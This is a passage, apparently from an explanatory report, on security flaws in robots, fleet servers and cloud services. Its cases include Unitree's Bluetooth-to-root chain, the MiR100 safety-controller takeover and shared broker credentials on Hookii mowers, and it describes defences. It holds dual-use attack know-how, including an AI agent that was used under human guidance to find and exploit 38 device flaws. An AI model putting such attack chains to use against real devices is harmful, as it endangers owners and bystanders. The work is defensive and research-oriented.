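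Laflamme's August 2026 attack combined several flaws in the G1 EDU. The robot would send its secret key over Bluetooth to any nearby device, without pairing. It encrypted the key so that only Unitree's cloud service could read it, but the service decrypted the key for anyone with a Unitree account, without checking whether that account owned the robot, according to The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026). With the key, an attacker could reach the Wi-Fi settings, where a memory error led to root access on the computer that controls the robot's walking. VulnCheck's *Unitree G1 EDU 1.5.2 BLE GATT RCE via WiFi Provisioning Stack* confirms that the attacker needed no login on the robot.

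The encryption worked as intended, but the trust boundary between the customer's account and the robot failed in a server that the owner could neither inspect nor repair. Because the flaw was in the server, however, Unitree could close the gap for every robot at once without waiting for owners to install an update. An attacker now needs an account linked to that particular robot, or a key obtained earlier.

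Paganini's *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (2026) reports that Unitree fixed the cloud service within about two months and paid a $5,000 reward. The flaws in the robot's own software took longer to fix. Unitree released new firmware on 1 September 2026 that reportedly blocks the attack, but Laflamme had not checked it himself, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026).

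The attack could spread from one G1 to another, but Laflamme tested this on only two robots in one room. The test shows that a worm is possible, but how far it would spread among robots with different firmware is unknown. Even a single takeover could have serious consequences. Laflamme lists spying through the cameras and microphones, changes to the onboard learned models, and the loss of collision detection on a machine that weighs about 40 kg.

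He also found a route into the G1 EDU that needs no Bluetooth. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76639* (2026) describes how an attacker on the local network could reach DDS through a bridge without authentication and then gain root access. In October, OffSeq's *CVE-2026-115995* (2026) listed another command-injection flaw in the Go2, with a severity of 9.4 out of 10. Exploiting it requires no login, but the user must unknowingly do something that helps the attacker. OffSeq had no reports of exploitation. Its AI-generated advice names firmware 1.1.11.5 as the official fix, although the list of affected versions beside it gives no version numbers.

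In the first three cases, the program that handled the attacker's input ran with root access. A set-up program needs permission to change the Wi-Fi settings, and a service for users' programs needs somewhere to run them, but neither needs control of the whole computer. Restricting their privileges would have made each flaw less damaging, though it would not have removed the flaws.

Unitree's many known flaws do not prove that its competitors are safer. Mayoral-Vilches told IEEE Spectrum that researchers focus on the company mainly because its robots are affordable and easy to buy. Researchers may never have examined a warehouse robot that only businesses can order.

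### The Vision 60's open Wi-Fi

A Wi-Fi password controls who can join a network but doesn't limit what they can do once connected, so a robot with no other check is open to anyone who has the password.

The Vision 60, made by Ghost Robotics, is a four-legged robot used by armed forces and security teams. INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2025) describes an unencrypted, unauthenticated command link that worked over Wi-Fi and the mobile phone network. An attacker could record genuine commands, imitate the operator's tablet and take full control. The robot also ran ROS 2 without authentication by default, so anyone on its network could read its data. An attacker could recover the Wi-Fi credentials from the control app.

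INCIBE's 2026 advisory of the same title covers a later version of the app. Anyone connected to the robot's internal Wi-Fi could open the administration page without logging in. They could then watch the live camera images, steer the robot, change its sensor settings and operate the emergency stop. A second flaw let an attacker with a modified app join a session without the operator noticing. A third let an attacker disconnect the operator and stop them from regaining control.

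Neither advisory lists a fix, and Modern Robotics & A.I. still knew of none in December 2026. Ghost Robotics may have repaired the flaws without telling INCIBE, but owners can't rely on that. The sensible precaution is to assume that anyone who can join the robot's Wi-Fi can drive it. The same caution applies to wheeled robots, since someone on the MiR-100's Wi-Fi could reach its safety controller.

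### Jamming and lost connections

Jamming can block a robot's wireless messages even when they are encrypted. A jammer transmits noise on the frequencies that the robot's radio uses, so the receiver cannot pick out the genuine signal. The attacker needs no password or software flaw, only a transmitter close enough to drown out the genuine signal. Metal shelving and lift shafts can also interrupt a connection, so a robot needs a way to handle lost messages even if nobody attacks it.

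Jamming disrupts an autonomous robot less than a remotely driven one, which loses its driver. The autonomous robot plans its route on board and can keep avoiding people without any connection. However, it stops receiving new jobs and traffic instructions from the fleet server, and it can no longer open doors or call lifts.

The most dangerous response to a lost connection is to carry on with the last command. If a remote driver has told a robot to go forward at 1.5 m/s, it could keep driving until it hits something. The motor program therefore needs to stop the wheels if no new speed command arrives within a set time. With a limit of 0.5 s, the robot travels 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 m before it begins to brake. If it slows by 1.5 m/s every second, braking takes another 1.5² / (2 × 1.5) = 0.75 m, for a total of 1.5 m. A limit of 0.1 s would shorten the total to 0.9 m, but the robot might then stop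 at every brief gap in the Wi-Fi.

A wheeled robot can stop easily because it stays upright on its own, but a legged robot has to keep balancing. Sabouri (2026), in *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots*, warns that a delay of 50 ms can make a four-legged robot misplace a foot on stairs and fall. This should matter mainly when the robot's balance depends on the delayed messages. A robot that controls its legs entirely from its own computer could tolerate a longer delay.

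Even a wheeled robot should not always stop where it is, because it could block a fire door or end up in the middle of a road. A better plan is to finish the crossing, drive slowly to a waiting place marked on the stored map, and stop there with a light or sound to alert staff. This relies on the robot's sensors, so if they also disagree with each other, it should stop at once.

If robots stop whenever they lose the connection, anyone with a jammer can halt deliveries, but if they keep driving, staff cannot recall them until the connection returns. For an indoor delivery robot, driving slowly for a short period and then stopping seems reasonable, since its safety controller works without a radio.

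A wireless emergency-stop button should transmit continuously, and the robot should stop as soon as the signal disappears. If the button sent a signal only when somebody pressed it, a jammer could disable it without anyone noticing. With continuous transmission, jamming causes an unnecessary stop, which is much less dangerous than a button that does not work.

An attacker may jam a secure connection in the hope that the robot will switch to a weaker one. When it reconnects, the robot should require the same authentication as before, and it should never reopen Bluetooth set-up just because the Wi-Fi has failed.

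## How do fleet servers, cloud accounts and updates put many robots at risk?

An attacker using a radio usually has to be near a robot, but a fleet server is already connected to every robot it manages and has permission to move them all. A manufacturer's cloud service may have similar access to robots in thousands of buildings, so one flaw in the service can expose all of those robots at once.

### How an order reaches a robot

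A fleet server assigns jobs to robots, sends them to charge, keeps them from blocking each other in narrow aisles, and communicates with doors and lifts. Many sites buy robots from several manufacturers and want one server to manage them all. VDA 5050, a common interface, makes this possible. Two German industry associations developed it, the VDA for carmakers and the VDMA for machinery makers. VDA's *Interface for the Communication between Mobile Robots and a Fleet Control* (2026) defines the current version, 3.0.0. This version is the first to take account of the main characteristics of robots that plan their own paths, according to a VDA announcement (2026).

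The server and the robots exchange messages through a central program called a broker, using MQTT, a messaging protocol also common in household devices. The broker forwards each message to the subscribers of its topic. VDA 5050 suggests giving each robot its own topics, whose names include the robot's serial number.

Suppose a robot has to take a pallet from a loading dock to a shelf. The fleet server publishes an order that lists four points on the route, called nodes (the dock, two junctions and the shelf), and the connections between them. The server releases the route only as far as the second junction, because another robot is working in the aisle beyond it. The broker forwards the order to the robot, which checks that the order is complete, that it can reach every node and that no other order is in progress. The robot then sets off, choosing its own path between nodes unless the order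 prescribes one.

On the way, the robot publishes the last node it passed, the nodes still ahead and any errors. When the aisle is clear, the server sends an update that releases the rest of the route. The robot accepts the update only if it starts at the last released node and has a higher number than the previous update. The robot stops at the second junction if it receives no update or loses contact with the broker, so a short released route limits how far it can travel out of contact.

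These checks catch lost, late and garbled messages, but they do not verify who sent them. A robot rejects a second order while it is carrying out the first, but the fleet server can cancel the first order, as can anyone else the broker allows to publish on the same topics. The table shows what false messages could do.

| Message | Normal sender | Possible effect of a false message |
|---|---|---|
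| Order | Fleet server | The robot takes its load to the wrong place |
| Immediate action, such as pause or cancel | Fleet server | Deliveries stop |
| Zones with special rules | Fleet server | The robot enters an area it should avoid |
| Status report | Robot | The server sends another robot into an occupied aisle |

### What VDA 5050 leaves to the operator

VDA 5050 leaves protection against false messages to whoever runs the broker. The current version states that "Protocol security needs to be taken into account by broker configuration". VDA's *Interface for the communication between automated guided vehicles and a master control* (2024), the previous version, has almost the same sentence. The current version also lists cybersecurity measures as outside its scope. A fleet can therefore comply fully with VDA 5050 even if its broker accepts commands from anyone on the network.

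The VDA 5050 message format leaves out security, so the installer may assume that the robot's manufacturer has dealt with it, while the manufacturer assumes the installer has. There are reasonable arguments for leaving it out. Large companies already have their own rules for logins and certificates, and a message format may outlast several generations of encryption. Security tools also exist, such as the TLS encryption supported by the MQTT software that the broker vendor HiveMQ proposes for VDA 5050. But even one minimum requirement, such as a separate login for each robot, would have reduced the risk.

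Operators can protect a broker with the same kinds of measures as in DDS Security: encryption, a separate certificate for each robot, and access rules that limit each robot to its own topics. These rules are easy to write because the topic names include each robot's serial number.

The previous version's designers planned for fleets of at least 1,000 vehicles. The current version has eight topics per robot, so a fleet of that size has 8,000. Each robot needs only eight of these, but a certificate stolen from one robot gives access to all of them if the installer writes a rule that accepts any serial number.

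### Five flaws in a hospital robot server

A program called the TUG Home Base Server controls Aethon's TUG robots, which carry medicine and supplies in hospitals. In late 2021, a researcher from Cynerio, a company that secures hospital equipment, noticed unusual network traffic at a customer's hospital that seemed to involve the lift and door sensors. Industrial Cyber's *Cynerio detects JekyllBot:5 vulnerabilities in Aethon TUG smart autonomous robots* describes how the traffic led the researcher to a server with an open web connection. Its web portal showed the robots' status, hospital maps, and pictures and video from the robots' cameras. Cynerio then found that an outsider could also control the robots.

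The company identified five flaws, caused mainly by the portal running its security checks in the user's browser instead of on the server. A web page can hide the button for adding an administrator from ordinary users, but they control their own browsers and can send the same request without the button. The server therefore has to check each request, but Aethon's server didn't do this.

GCVE's *CVE-2022-1070* (2022), an entry in a European catalogue of security flaws, describes how an attacker could connect to the server without a login and take control of the robots. Another GCVE entry (2022) covers a flaw that let such an attacker create administrators and change or delete existing users.

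Other flaws put the hospital's own computers at risk. An attacker could plant code in the portal, and it would run in the browsers of staff who logged in. Putting the robots on a separate network would not fully prevent this if staff opened the portal from their office computers.

Cynerio warned that attackers could delay medicines, block lifts, watch patients or drive robots into people. It presented these as possibilities, not actual attacks. A collision would also have depended on whether the robot's own obstacle detection still worked.

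Hundreds of hospitals used the robots, and some had made the server accessible from the internet. At the others, an attacker would first have needed access to the hospital's network. Aethon changed the firewalls at hospitals with exposed servers while it prepared the fixes. According to HC3's *ICS Advisory* (2022), an alert from the American health department, the company checked the firewalls at every site and moved to update the servers to version 24, which did not have the flaws. Some hospitals' robots also needed new firmware and an operating system update.

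### One vacuum's certificate for a whole region

A server that requires a login must also check what each user may do, a step called authorization. Shark's robot vacuums had an authorization flaw in 2026.

A researcher known as tokay0 took apart a Shark vacuum he had bought and copied the certificate it used to connect to Amazon's cloud. The certificate should have worked only for that vacuum's messages. According to Tom's Hardware's *Robot vacuum flaw lets one stolen certificate run root commands*, it also worked for other Shark vacuums in the same Amazon region, the area that a group of data centres serves. The vacuums accepted a type of cloud message that could run commands with root access, so one certificate could give an attacker full control of other people's machines.

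tokay0 tested the attack only on his own vacuums. With the certificate from one, he took control of a different model and watched its live camera images. CyberInsider adds that he could also steer the vacuum remotely. The vacuums he tested kept maps of the home and stored the Wi-Fi password unencrypted.

The much larger numbers in news reports are counts of vacuums he saw on the network. In 24 hours of monitoring one region, he counted 1,517,605 serial numbers. Of these, 673,816 (44%) sent a reply associated with the command feature. Vacuum Wars' *Shark Robot Vacuum Security Vulnerability Report from Researcher* (2026) notes that he did not test or compromise these devices individually, and that there was no public evidence of attacks on customers. The total at risk could have been lower, because some of the vacuums might have resisted a real attack, or higher, because the count covers only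 one region on one day. tokay0 called the number "difficult to estimate", as quoted in Malwarebytes' *Shark vacuum flaw exposes cameras, home maps and Wi-Fi passwords* (2026).

The attack required physical access to one vacuum, but anyone could buy one and take it apart at home. After that, the attacker could work over the internet.

Another Shark vacuum with older firmware had stricter cloud permissions, so the manufacturer, SharkNinja, may have introduced the mistake when it changed how it set up newer devices. Unitree's cloud service had a similar authorization flaw because it decrypted a robot's key without checking who owned the robot.

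By tokay0's account, he reported the flaw on 1 March 2026 and SharkNinja acknowledged it on 12 March. In early July the company promised to finish its work by the 10th but missed that date. He also says the company played down the severity and questioned whether the flaw needed a CVE. He published his findings on 13 July without the attack code. *Security vulnerability found in Shark robot vacuum* (Rogerson, 2026) reports that SharkNinja fixed the flaw on 20 July and told reporters it had "completely addressed" the problem.

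### Shared credentials and an AI agent

Each Shark vacuum had its own certificate, but Hookii, which makes the Neomow robot lawnmower, gave all its mowers the same login for its broker. Mayoral-Vilches, Ayucar-Carbajo and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity AI*, found this with the help of an AI agent, a program that uses a language model to plan and carry out a series of actions.

The agent got into a mower through a maintenance service that required no login, and found the shared credentials stored there. The broker's administration page also still had its factory-default login. The agent used that page to count 267 connected mowers and confirm that it could publish commands to any of them. The team did not drive these mowers around their owners' gardens.

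If each mower had its own restricted login, a thief could use a stolen login only for that mower, and Hookii could cancel it without affecting anyone else. Cancelling a shared login disconnects every customer until each mower has a new login. Owners could do little to protect themselves because each mower had its own mobile-network modem, which bypassed any protection on their home networks.

The team also examined the Hypershell X, a powered exoskeleton that helps people walk, and the HOBOT S7 Pro, a window-cleaning robot. The agent received only each product's name and access to the device. It looked for network and Bluetooth connections, tested them for weaknesses and developed working attacks where it could. The team reported 38 flaws: 9 in the mower, 12 in the exoskeleton and 17 in the window cleaner.

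People guided the agent's assessments and intervened for safety reasons when tests reached the manufacturers' cloud servers. The evidence for some of the 38 findings is weaker than for others. The team found two of the exoskeleton flaws, including one that might reverse its motor settings, by reading the app's code, and did not confirm them with a working attack. A third exoskeleton finding, about Bluetooth pairing, also came from code analysis. For the window cleaner, the team inferred one flaw from a chip manufacturer's default settings and saw another only once. Two other findings concern privacy law rather than ways to break in. The main result does not depend on these seven findings, since 31 remain without them.

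Most of the team worked for Alias Robotics, which develops the agent and sells security software for robots. The company benefits if readers conclude that attackers have powerful new tools and that owners need new defences.

The paper's strongest claim about speed also goes beyond its data. Its summary suggests that finding the 38 flaws would previously have taken months of specialized research, but its comparison lists about 7 hours with the agent and an estimated 33 hours for human experts. Neither figure comes from a controlled test. A separate team examined the exoskeleton without the agent and got similar results in about 5 hours.

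### How much skill does an attacker need?

Some of these attacks were easy before AI agents existed. Cynerio's lead researcher said in 2022 that exploiting the Aethon flaws required "a very low skill set". An attacker does not need to be an expert to use a service that requires no login. Expertise matters more for finding that service on an unfamiliar product and working out its message format, and AI agents help most with these tasks.

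The people guiding the agent in the Alias Robotics study were specialists in robot security, so the study does not show that a beginner could do the same. A case from February 2026 is more informative. Sammy Azdoufal, a software engineer, wanted to steer his DJI Romo robot vacuum with a game controller, so he used an AI coding assistant to work out how it communicated with DJI's servers. The servers then gave him an owner's access to nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries (Fortune, 2026). He could have watched through their cameras, switched on their microphones and compiled floor plans of their owners' homes. He reported the flaw, which he had found by accident.

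These cases suggest that a competent programmer with an AI assistant can now find serious flaws in a badly protected consumer robot. They provide much less evidence about well-protected industrial fleets, because all the products involved lacked basic checks.

AI tools have also improved since these tests. In December 2026 Modern Robotics & A.I. described an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude models, given a body of code and no hints, found 11 of 21 known "logic bugs". Logic bugs are mistakes, such as a missing ownership check, that make software do the wrong thing without crashing. The manufacturer has an advantage in finding them because it has the code of its own cloud server, which an outside attacker usually does not.

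That advantage helps only if the manufacturer looks for flaws and fixes them. When the Alias Robotics team tried to report its findings, Hypershell replied that it was not pursuing vulnerability reports or outside security research. The team chose not to request CVEs for any of the 38 flaws, so an owner who searches the public CVE catalogue may not find them.

### Signed and unsigned updates

An update replaces some or all of a robot's software, so anyone who can install one can control whatever that software controls. Manufacturers can digitally sign updates so that robots can reject forged ones.

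Before releasing an update, the manufacturer runs the file through a hash function, which reduces it to a short string of digits called a hash. The manufacturer uses a private key to create a signature for that hash. Each robot stores the matching public key, which can check signatures but not create them. When the robot receives an update, it calculates the file's hash and checks it against the signature. If an attacker has changed even one character, the hash is different and the robot rejects the file. The attacker cannot create a valid signature for the altered file without the private key.

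A robot that checks an update's signature itself can detect tampering even if an attacker controls the Wi-Fi network or the server that delivers the file. Without a signature, the robot has to trust every computer that handles the file.

The Hypershell exoskeleton checked its updates with a 16-bit checksum. A randomly damaged file would pass this check only about once in 65,536 (2¹⁶) times. But an attacker can calculate the correct checksum for any altered file, so the check doesn't protect against deliberate changes.

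The HOBOT window cleaner accepted firmware data from strangers over Bluetooth without checking a signature, and its manufacturer delivered updates over an unencrypted internet connection. Researchers sent the robot only harmless test data, so they did not show that it would run a complete replacement program. Wetzels and colleagues found that missing signatures are common in industrial devices too.

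A malicious update can do more lasting damage than a false order because the altered software remains after a restart, while the order ends when the robot reaches its destination. The software could send false status reports to the fleet server, replace the robot's learned models or block later updates. An attacker who controls the server that distributes updates could send the same software to every robot that accepts unsigned files.

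An update with a valid signature can still be unsafe. An attacker who steals the private key, or breaks into the computers where the manufacturer builds its software, can produce a malicious update with a valid signature. An old update with a known flaw also keeps its valid signature, so robots should normally refuse to install a version older than the one they have.

A genuine update can contain a mistake that stops the robots from working. A manufacturer can limit the damage by updating a small group first. If it sends an update to 10 robots in a fleet of 1,000 and waits a day, a serious fault stops 1% of the fleet instead of all of it. But an urgent security fix then reaches the other 990 robots a day later.

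### Repairing every robot at once

A central server can also make repairs much faster. SharkNinja only had to change permissions in its cloud account to protect every affected vacuum, including those whose owners never heard about the flaw, without a firmware update. *DJI Romo Robot Vacuum Security Flaw Allowed Remote Camera and Data Access* (Tatar, 2026) reports that DJI also deployed its patches automatically. Aethon had more work because its servers and robots were spread across many hospitals.

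The speed of a central repair still depends on the manufacturer. SharkNinja fixed its flaw 141 days after tokay0 reported it, but only 7 days after he published his findings. Meanwhile, customers could not fix the flaw themselves, although they could disconnect their vacuums from the internet. DJI fixed its flaw within weeks and later paid the researcher $30,000.

Strangers can't use the cloud to command a robot that works entirely offline, and Tom's Hardware reports growing interest in offline robot vacuums. But if an offline robot has a flaw, each owner has to install the fix. If a third of owners never do, a third of the robots remain vulnerable, although an attacker would have to reach each one separately.

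A warehouse or hospital can combine the two approaches by running the fleet server and broker on its own network while still getting signed updates from the manufacturer. The robots can then keep working if the manufacturer's cloud fails or an attacker takes it over, and the operator can test updates on a few robots before installing them on the rest. This requires staff who can configure a broker and respond quickly to security warnings. A small site without such staff may be safer with a manufacturer's cloud service, if each robot has its own credentials and the manufacturer has a good record of fixing flaws.

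## How do separate weaknesses combine, and can the safety system stop them?

Attackers often need more than one weakness to control a robot. Laflamme's attack on the Unitree G1 EDU, for example, needed an insecure cloud service to obtain the robot's key and then a memory error to gain root access. Each new connection or sensor may roughly multiply the number of routes an attacker can take once inside, but it does not multiply the chance of finding a way in.

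### The chance of a usable flaw

The imaginary guided vehicle had 6 entry points and the autonomous robot had 18. Suppose each entry point has a 5% chance of a flaw that an attacker can use, and that these chances are independent. The chance of at least one usable flaw is then:

- guided vehicle: 1 − 0.95⁶ = 26%
- autonomous robot: 1 − 0.95¹⁸ = 60%

Tripling the number of entry points therefore makes a robot about 2.3 times as likely to have at least one usable flaw. The average number of usable flaws triples, from 0.3 to 0.9, but some robots have two or three, and an attacker needs only one to get in.

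The 5% is invented, and the comparison depends on it. At 1%, the guided vehicle has a 6% chance of having a way in and the autonomous robot has a 17% chance, nearly three times as high. At 20%, the chances are 74% and 98%, so the robot's extra entry points make it only about a third more likely to have a way in, because the guided vehicle probably has one already.

Independence is a more doubtful assumption, because manufacturers reuse passwords and code. If a single password protected all 18 entry points and had a 5% chance of leaking, an attacker would have only a 5% chance of getting in, but would get through all 18 at once. Reuse does the most harm when a robot relies on two barriers. If the Wi-Fi and the safety controller each have an independent 5% chance of failing, both fail in 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of cases. If they fail for the same reason, both fail in 5% of cases, which is 20 times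 as often.

### Routes through the robot

An attacker who gets into a robot still has to reach something worth controlling. Suppose the robot has six network connections, three internal computers and two targets (the motor commands and the safety controller's program). On an undivided network, every connection leads to every computer and every computer leads to both targets, so there are 6 × 3 × 2 = 36 routes. A seventh connection would add 6 routes, and a fourth computer would add 12.

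Now suppose the manufacturer removes the safety controller from the network and adds a gateway, a computer that checks every motor command before passing it on. The attacker can still start from any of the six connections, but every route must pass through the gateway and can only end at the motors. That leaves 6 × 1 × 1 = 6 routes.

This simplified count leaves out sensors and physical access, and it treats detours through several internal computers as the same route. The 36 routes share steps, so they don't give an attacker 36 separate chances. If none of the internal computers requires a login, anyone who gets through one connection can reach both targets. If each connection has a 5% chance of a flaw, the attacker's chance of reaching them is 26%, whether the robot has three internal computers or thirty. A gateway with its own independent 5% chance of a flaw lowers the chance of reaching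 the motors to 0.26 × 0.05 = 1.3%. The gateway helps much less if it has the same password as the Wi-Fi.

### The MiR100

The MiR100 is a transport robot from Mobile Industrial Robots (MiR), a Danish company whose machines work in factories and hospitals. Its laser scanners send signals to a safety controller made by SICK. In November 2019, Taurer, Breiling and colleagues reported in *Case study* that they had disabled this safety system remotely.

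The attack Zhu and colleagues describe combined three ordinary weaknesses. The robot ran its own Wi-Fi hotspot with a default password. Nothing separated the hotspot from the computers inside the robot, so anyone who joined it could reach the safety controller. The password protecting the controller's program was also still the default. The researchers could therefore alter the program so that neither the scanners nor the emergency stop would stop the robot. They considered this a serious danger to people because such robots can carry up to 250 kg.

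The change was also hard to notice. GCVE's *CVE-2020-10276* (2020) points out that navigation still worked, so the robot would probably have kept steering around boxes and people until somebody stepped out too suddenly for the navigation software to react.

Alias Robotics began studying robots made by Mobile Industrial Robots (MiR) in early 2020 and found that their ROS software accepted commands without authentication. According to GCVE's *CVE-2020-10271* (2020), an attacker who combined this flaw with the Wi-Fi password could control the whole robot. This overstates the attacker's control, because MiR's advisory, *PSA-004* (2021), states that the flaw did not affect the emergency stop.

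An attacker who took over ROS could choose where the robot went, but the separate safety controller could still stop it in front of a person. Altering the safety program removed that protection but did not give the attacker control of the driving. On the MiR100, an attacker who joined the Wi-Fi could carry out both attacks.

### A disputed disclosure and an incomplete repair

Alias Robotics reported its findings to MiR on 4 May 2020 and published 14 flaws on 24 June, well before its usual 90-day deadline. In *The week of Mobile Industrial Robots' bugs*, Alias Robotics complains that MiR disregarded warnings from other researchers in 2019 and would discuss cooperation only under a ten-year confidentiality agreement. However, Taurer and colleagues wrote in 2019 that MiR had acknowledged their finding and was working on it. Alias Robotics also used the disclosure to promote its own security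 product for MiR robots, so its account of MiR's attitude calls for some caution. But MiR has confirmed the main flaws.

Alias Robotics tested the MiR100 and MiR200. CISA's *Mobile Industrial Robots Vehicles and MiR Fleet Software* adds the MiR250, MiR500 and MiR1000 to the affected models and notes that attack code is public. GCVE's records also list five robots sold by other companies, which suggests that products built on MiR's technology have the same weaknesses.

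Mobile Industrial Robots (MiR) published its advisories in May 2021 and last revised them in September 2025. The table combines PSA-004 with *PSA-002* (2021), on the Wi-Fi, and *PSA-007* (2021), on the safety controller.

| Weakness | What it allowed | MiR's remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Default Wi-Fi password | Access to the robot's internal network | Unique passwords on robots shipped from June 2020; owners should turn the hotspot off after set-up |
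| ROS without authentication | Control of the driving software | Firewall for one interface from software 2.10.2.1; authentication for the other from version 3 |
| Default safety controller password | Loss of the scanners' protection and the emergency stop | Unique passwords on robots shipped from June 2020; owners of older robots must change theirs |

The safety flaw is fixed only on newer robots and on older ones whose owners have changed the password, although Zhu and colleagues describe it as fixed. MiR lists every software version as affected, so a robot from 2019 with fully updated software may still have the default password on its safety controller. There seems to be no public count of how many do.

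In *Offensive Robot Cybersecurity*, Mayoral-Vilches (2025) argues that manufacturers' lack of accountability shifts the burden of security to users. The older MiR robots are a fair example. MiR could have sent technicians to change the passwords, although doing so across many countries would have been expensive.

Newer robots still carry some risk. Mobile Industrial Robots (MiR) warns that an attacker on the customer's own Wi-Fi could still reach one of the ROS interfaces, and the robots' web interface came with default passwords. In November 2026, MiR announced in its *Security Advisories* that it was investigating whether new flaws in PHP, a programming language for websites, affected its products.

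### What an independent safety controller prevents

A safety controller can stop a robot from hitting a person whether the cause is a false speed command, a misleading sign or a malicious order from the fleet server. This makes it especially useful against new attacks, because its designers did not have to predict them. But it needs its own source of reliable information and a program that an intruder cannot change.

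The safety controller should, for example, read the wheels' speed through its own wiring rather than get it from the main computer. Robots need a longer clear zone ahead when they drive faster. With the brakes assumed in the jamming example, a robot needs 0.75 m to stop from 1.5 m/s but only about 0.08 m from 0.5 m/s. If the safety controller relied on the main computer for the speed, an attacker who controlled that computer could report 0.5 m/s while driving at 1.5 m/s, and the safety controller would monitor a zone that was far too short.

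The same problem can arise when a robot docks. To reach a charger or drive under a cart, it may have to come closer to an object than the scanners normally allow, so its software requests a smaller protective zone. The safety controller should grant the request only at a very low speed and for a short time. Otherwise an attacker could request the smallest zone and keep it active.

### What it cannot prevent

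A safety controller cannot distinguish a false obstacle from a real one, so it stops the robot for both. If someone takes three minutes to check and restart a robot, 20 false stops waste an hour. Repeated stops could also lead the owner to shrink the protective zone, which would put people at risk.

A safety controller also cannot prevent wrong deliveries or spying, so these need their own barriers. A medicine drawer could require a code from the right ward to open, so a misdirected robot would cause a delay instead of a mix-up. A camera that the robot needs only for parking could have a shutter that closes at other times.

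A typical safety scanner sweeps one horizontal plane a short distance above the floor, so it can detect a person's legs but may miss a tabletop or the raised forks of a forklift. Depth cameras can detect these obstacles, but on many robots they send data only to the navigation software, which the attacker may control.

Stairs leading down are worse because the drop looks like free space to a horizontal scanner. If an attacker has shifted the map's keep-out zone away from the staircase, nothing triggers the safety controller to stop the robot. Downward-facing sensors wired directly to the safety controller would help. A gate at the top of the stairs would work even if every computer on the robot had failed.

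The Triton malware, which became public in December 2017, attacked the safety controllers of an industrial plant. samvartaka (2018) argues that taking over these controllers does not automatically give an attacker control of the plant's safety. Plants may also have enclosures, blast dampers, alarms and emergency procedures, and an attacker would need to understand how that particular plant works.

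This is less reassuring for a mobile robot, which works among people without a fence. An attacker needs no knowledge of chemistry to cause a collision. The remaining protection may be a rubber bumper, a low top speed and people's ability to step aside. A mechanical limit on speed would be especially useful because software cannot remove it, but it would slow every delivery.

### Where segmentation helps

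*Smart Factory Security*, a case study of a modular manufacturing system, found that an intruder could gain full control of the plant because its network had no internal divisions. CISA advises owners of MiR robots to put control networks behind firewalls and keep them separate from the business network.

Isolating the robots from the rest of the hospital's network is good advice, but it would not have stopped the attack on the MiR100's safety controller. The robot broadcast its own Wi-Fi, so an attacker within range could connect without going through the hospital's network. Usually only the manufacturer can isolate the safety controller from the Wi-Fi inside the robot.

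Each boundary also needs exceptions. A hospital robot may have to communicate with the fleet server, the lifts, an update server and a maintenance company. An attacker who takes over any of these can use its permitted connection to reach the robot. This is how the attackers got through the firewalls in the red-team exercise on the model assembly line. For remote maintenance, CISA recommends an encrypted virtual private network, but warns that it is only as secure as the devices connected to it.

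The main drawback of segmentation is the work of setting up the rules and keeping them current. A missing rule can leave a robot waiting outside a lift. A gateway inside the robot also adds a small delay and another part that can fail. If it delays each motor command by 5 ms, a robot moving at 1.5 m/s travels less than 1 cm further before it responds, so the delay is a poor reason to leave the gateway out.

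### Authenticated messages and signed safety programs

Authenticated messages, such as those of DDS Security, would have let the MiR100's motor program reject a stranger's speed commands, though they take some computing time and require managing certificates. They work best with segmentation, because a firewall can keep strangers away from the programs that are allowed to send commands.

A safety controller usually runs its own software outside ROS, so it needs separate protection. The best option is a digital signature on its program, which would let the controller reject any version that the manufacturer had not approved. However, a customer who wants to adjust the protective zones for a wider cart would then need approval from someone with the signing key. If the manufacturer goes out of business, there may be nobody left to approve changes.

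MiR's simpler measure is to give each robot a unique password, so one robot's password no longer gives access to the others. But MiR supplies each password on a printed sheet, so the owner of 50 robots must keep 50 sheets both secure and available to technicians.

### One-way links

The strongest way to protect the safety controller's program is to remove the main computer's route to it. The main computer needs to receive the reason for a motor stop, but it does not need to change the program. A one-way link can carry this status without allowing anything back. In one common design, a light source at the safety controller's end sends data to a light detector at the main computer's end, and there is no hardware to send data the other way. An attacker who controls the main computer then cannot send the safety controller a command, even with the right password.

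A strict one-way link would also block legitimate requests, such as one for a smaller zone while docking. A few on-off wires could carry these. Two wires can transmit only four different requests, so engineers can check that the robot is safe under all of them, as they can with the three inputs of the water tank's PLC.

The link's main drawback is that nobody can update the safety program remotely, so a technician has to connect to each robot by hand. At 20 minutes per robot, an update to 100 robots takes about 33 hours, plus travel. That seems acceptable for a program that should rarely change, but it also delays fixing faults in the program. A physical switch that must be turned before anyone can change the program is a cheaper compromise. The connection remains two-way, so the switch protects the program only while it is in the locked position.

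Neither measure protects against false light aimed at the scanners or physical tampering by an intruder. Published tests of one-way links on mobile robots also seem to be lacking, so the case for these links rests on their design.

### The EU Machinery Regulation

In 2021, Zhu and colleagues wrote that safety regulations did not require security measures. In the European Union, this will change on 20 January 2027, when the Machinery Regulation replaces the Machinery Directive of 2006. This date appears in the regulation's consolidated text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, and in Interempresas' *Reglamento de Máquinas y Reglamento de Ciberresiliencia, leídos desde la planta*, a Spanish trade article of 3 November 2026.

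Section 1.1.9 of the regulation's third annex requires that connecting another device to a machine, directly or remotely, not lead to a hazardous situation. Manufacturers must protect the software and data that safety depends on against accidental or intentional corruption. The machine must identify the software it needs to operate safely and record every intervention in it, including authorized ones. Section 1.2.1 requires control systems to withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts by outsiders to create a hazard, where the risks make this appropriate.

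The MiR100 as shipped in 2019 would probably not have met these requirements, because joining its Wi-Fi was enough to put its safety program at risk. Since the altered robot otherwise behaved normally, the record of interventions would also have helped, but only if someone read it and the attacker could not erase it.

The regulation specifies the required result but lets the manufacturer choose the method. A European standard, EN 50742, should supply the technical detail. Draft minutes from an April meeting, the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026), list October 2026 as the target date for publishing the standard.

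The standard also affects who has to approve a safety controller. The regulation's list of higher-risk products includes devices that detect people and logic units that perform safety functions. Manufacturers may certify these products themselves only if they fully apply suitable official standards. Otherwise, a notified body, which is an independent organization authorized by a government, must assess the product. A notified body must always assess safety components that have self-evolving behaviour based on machine learning.

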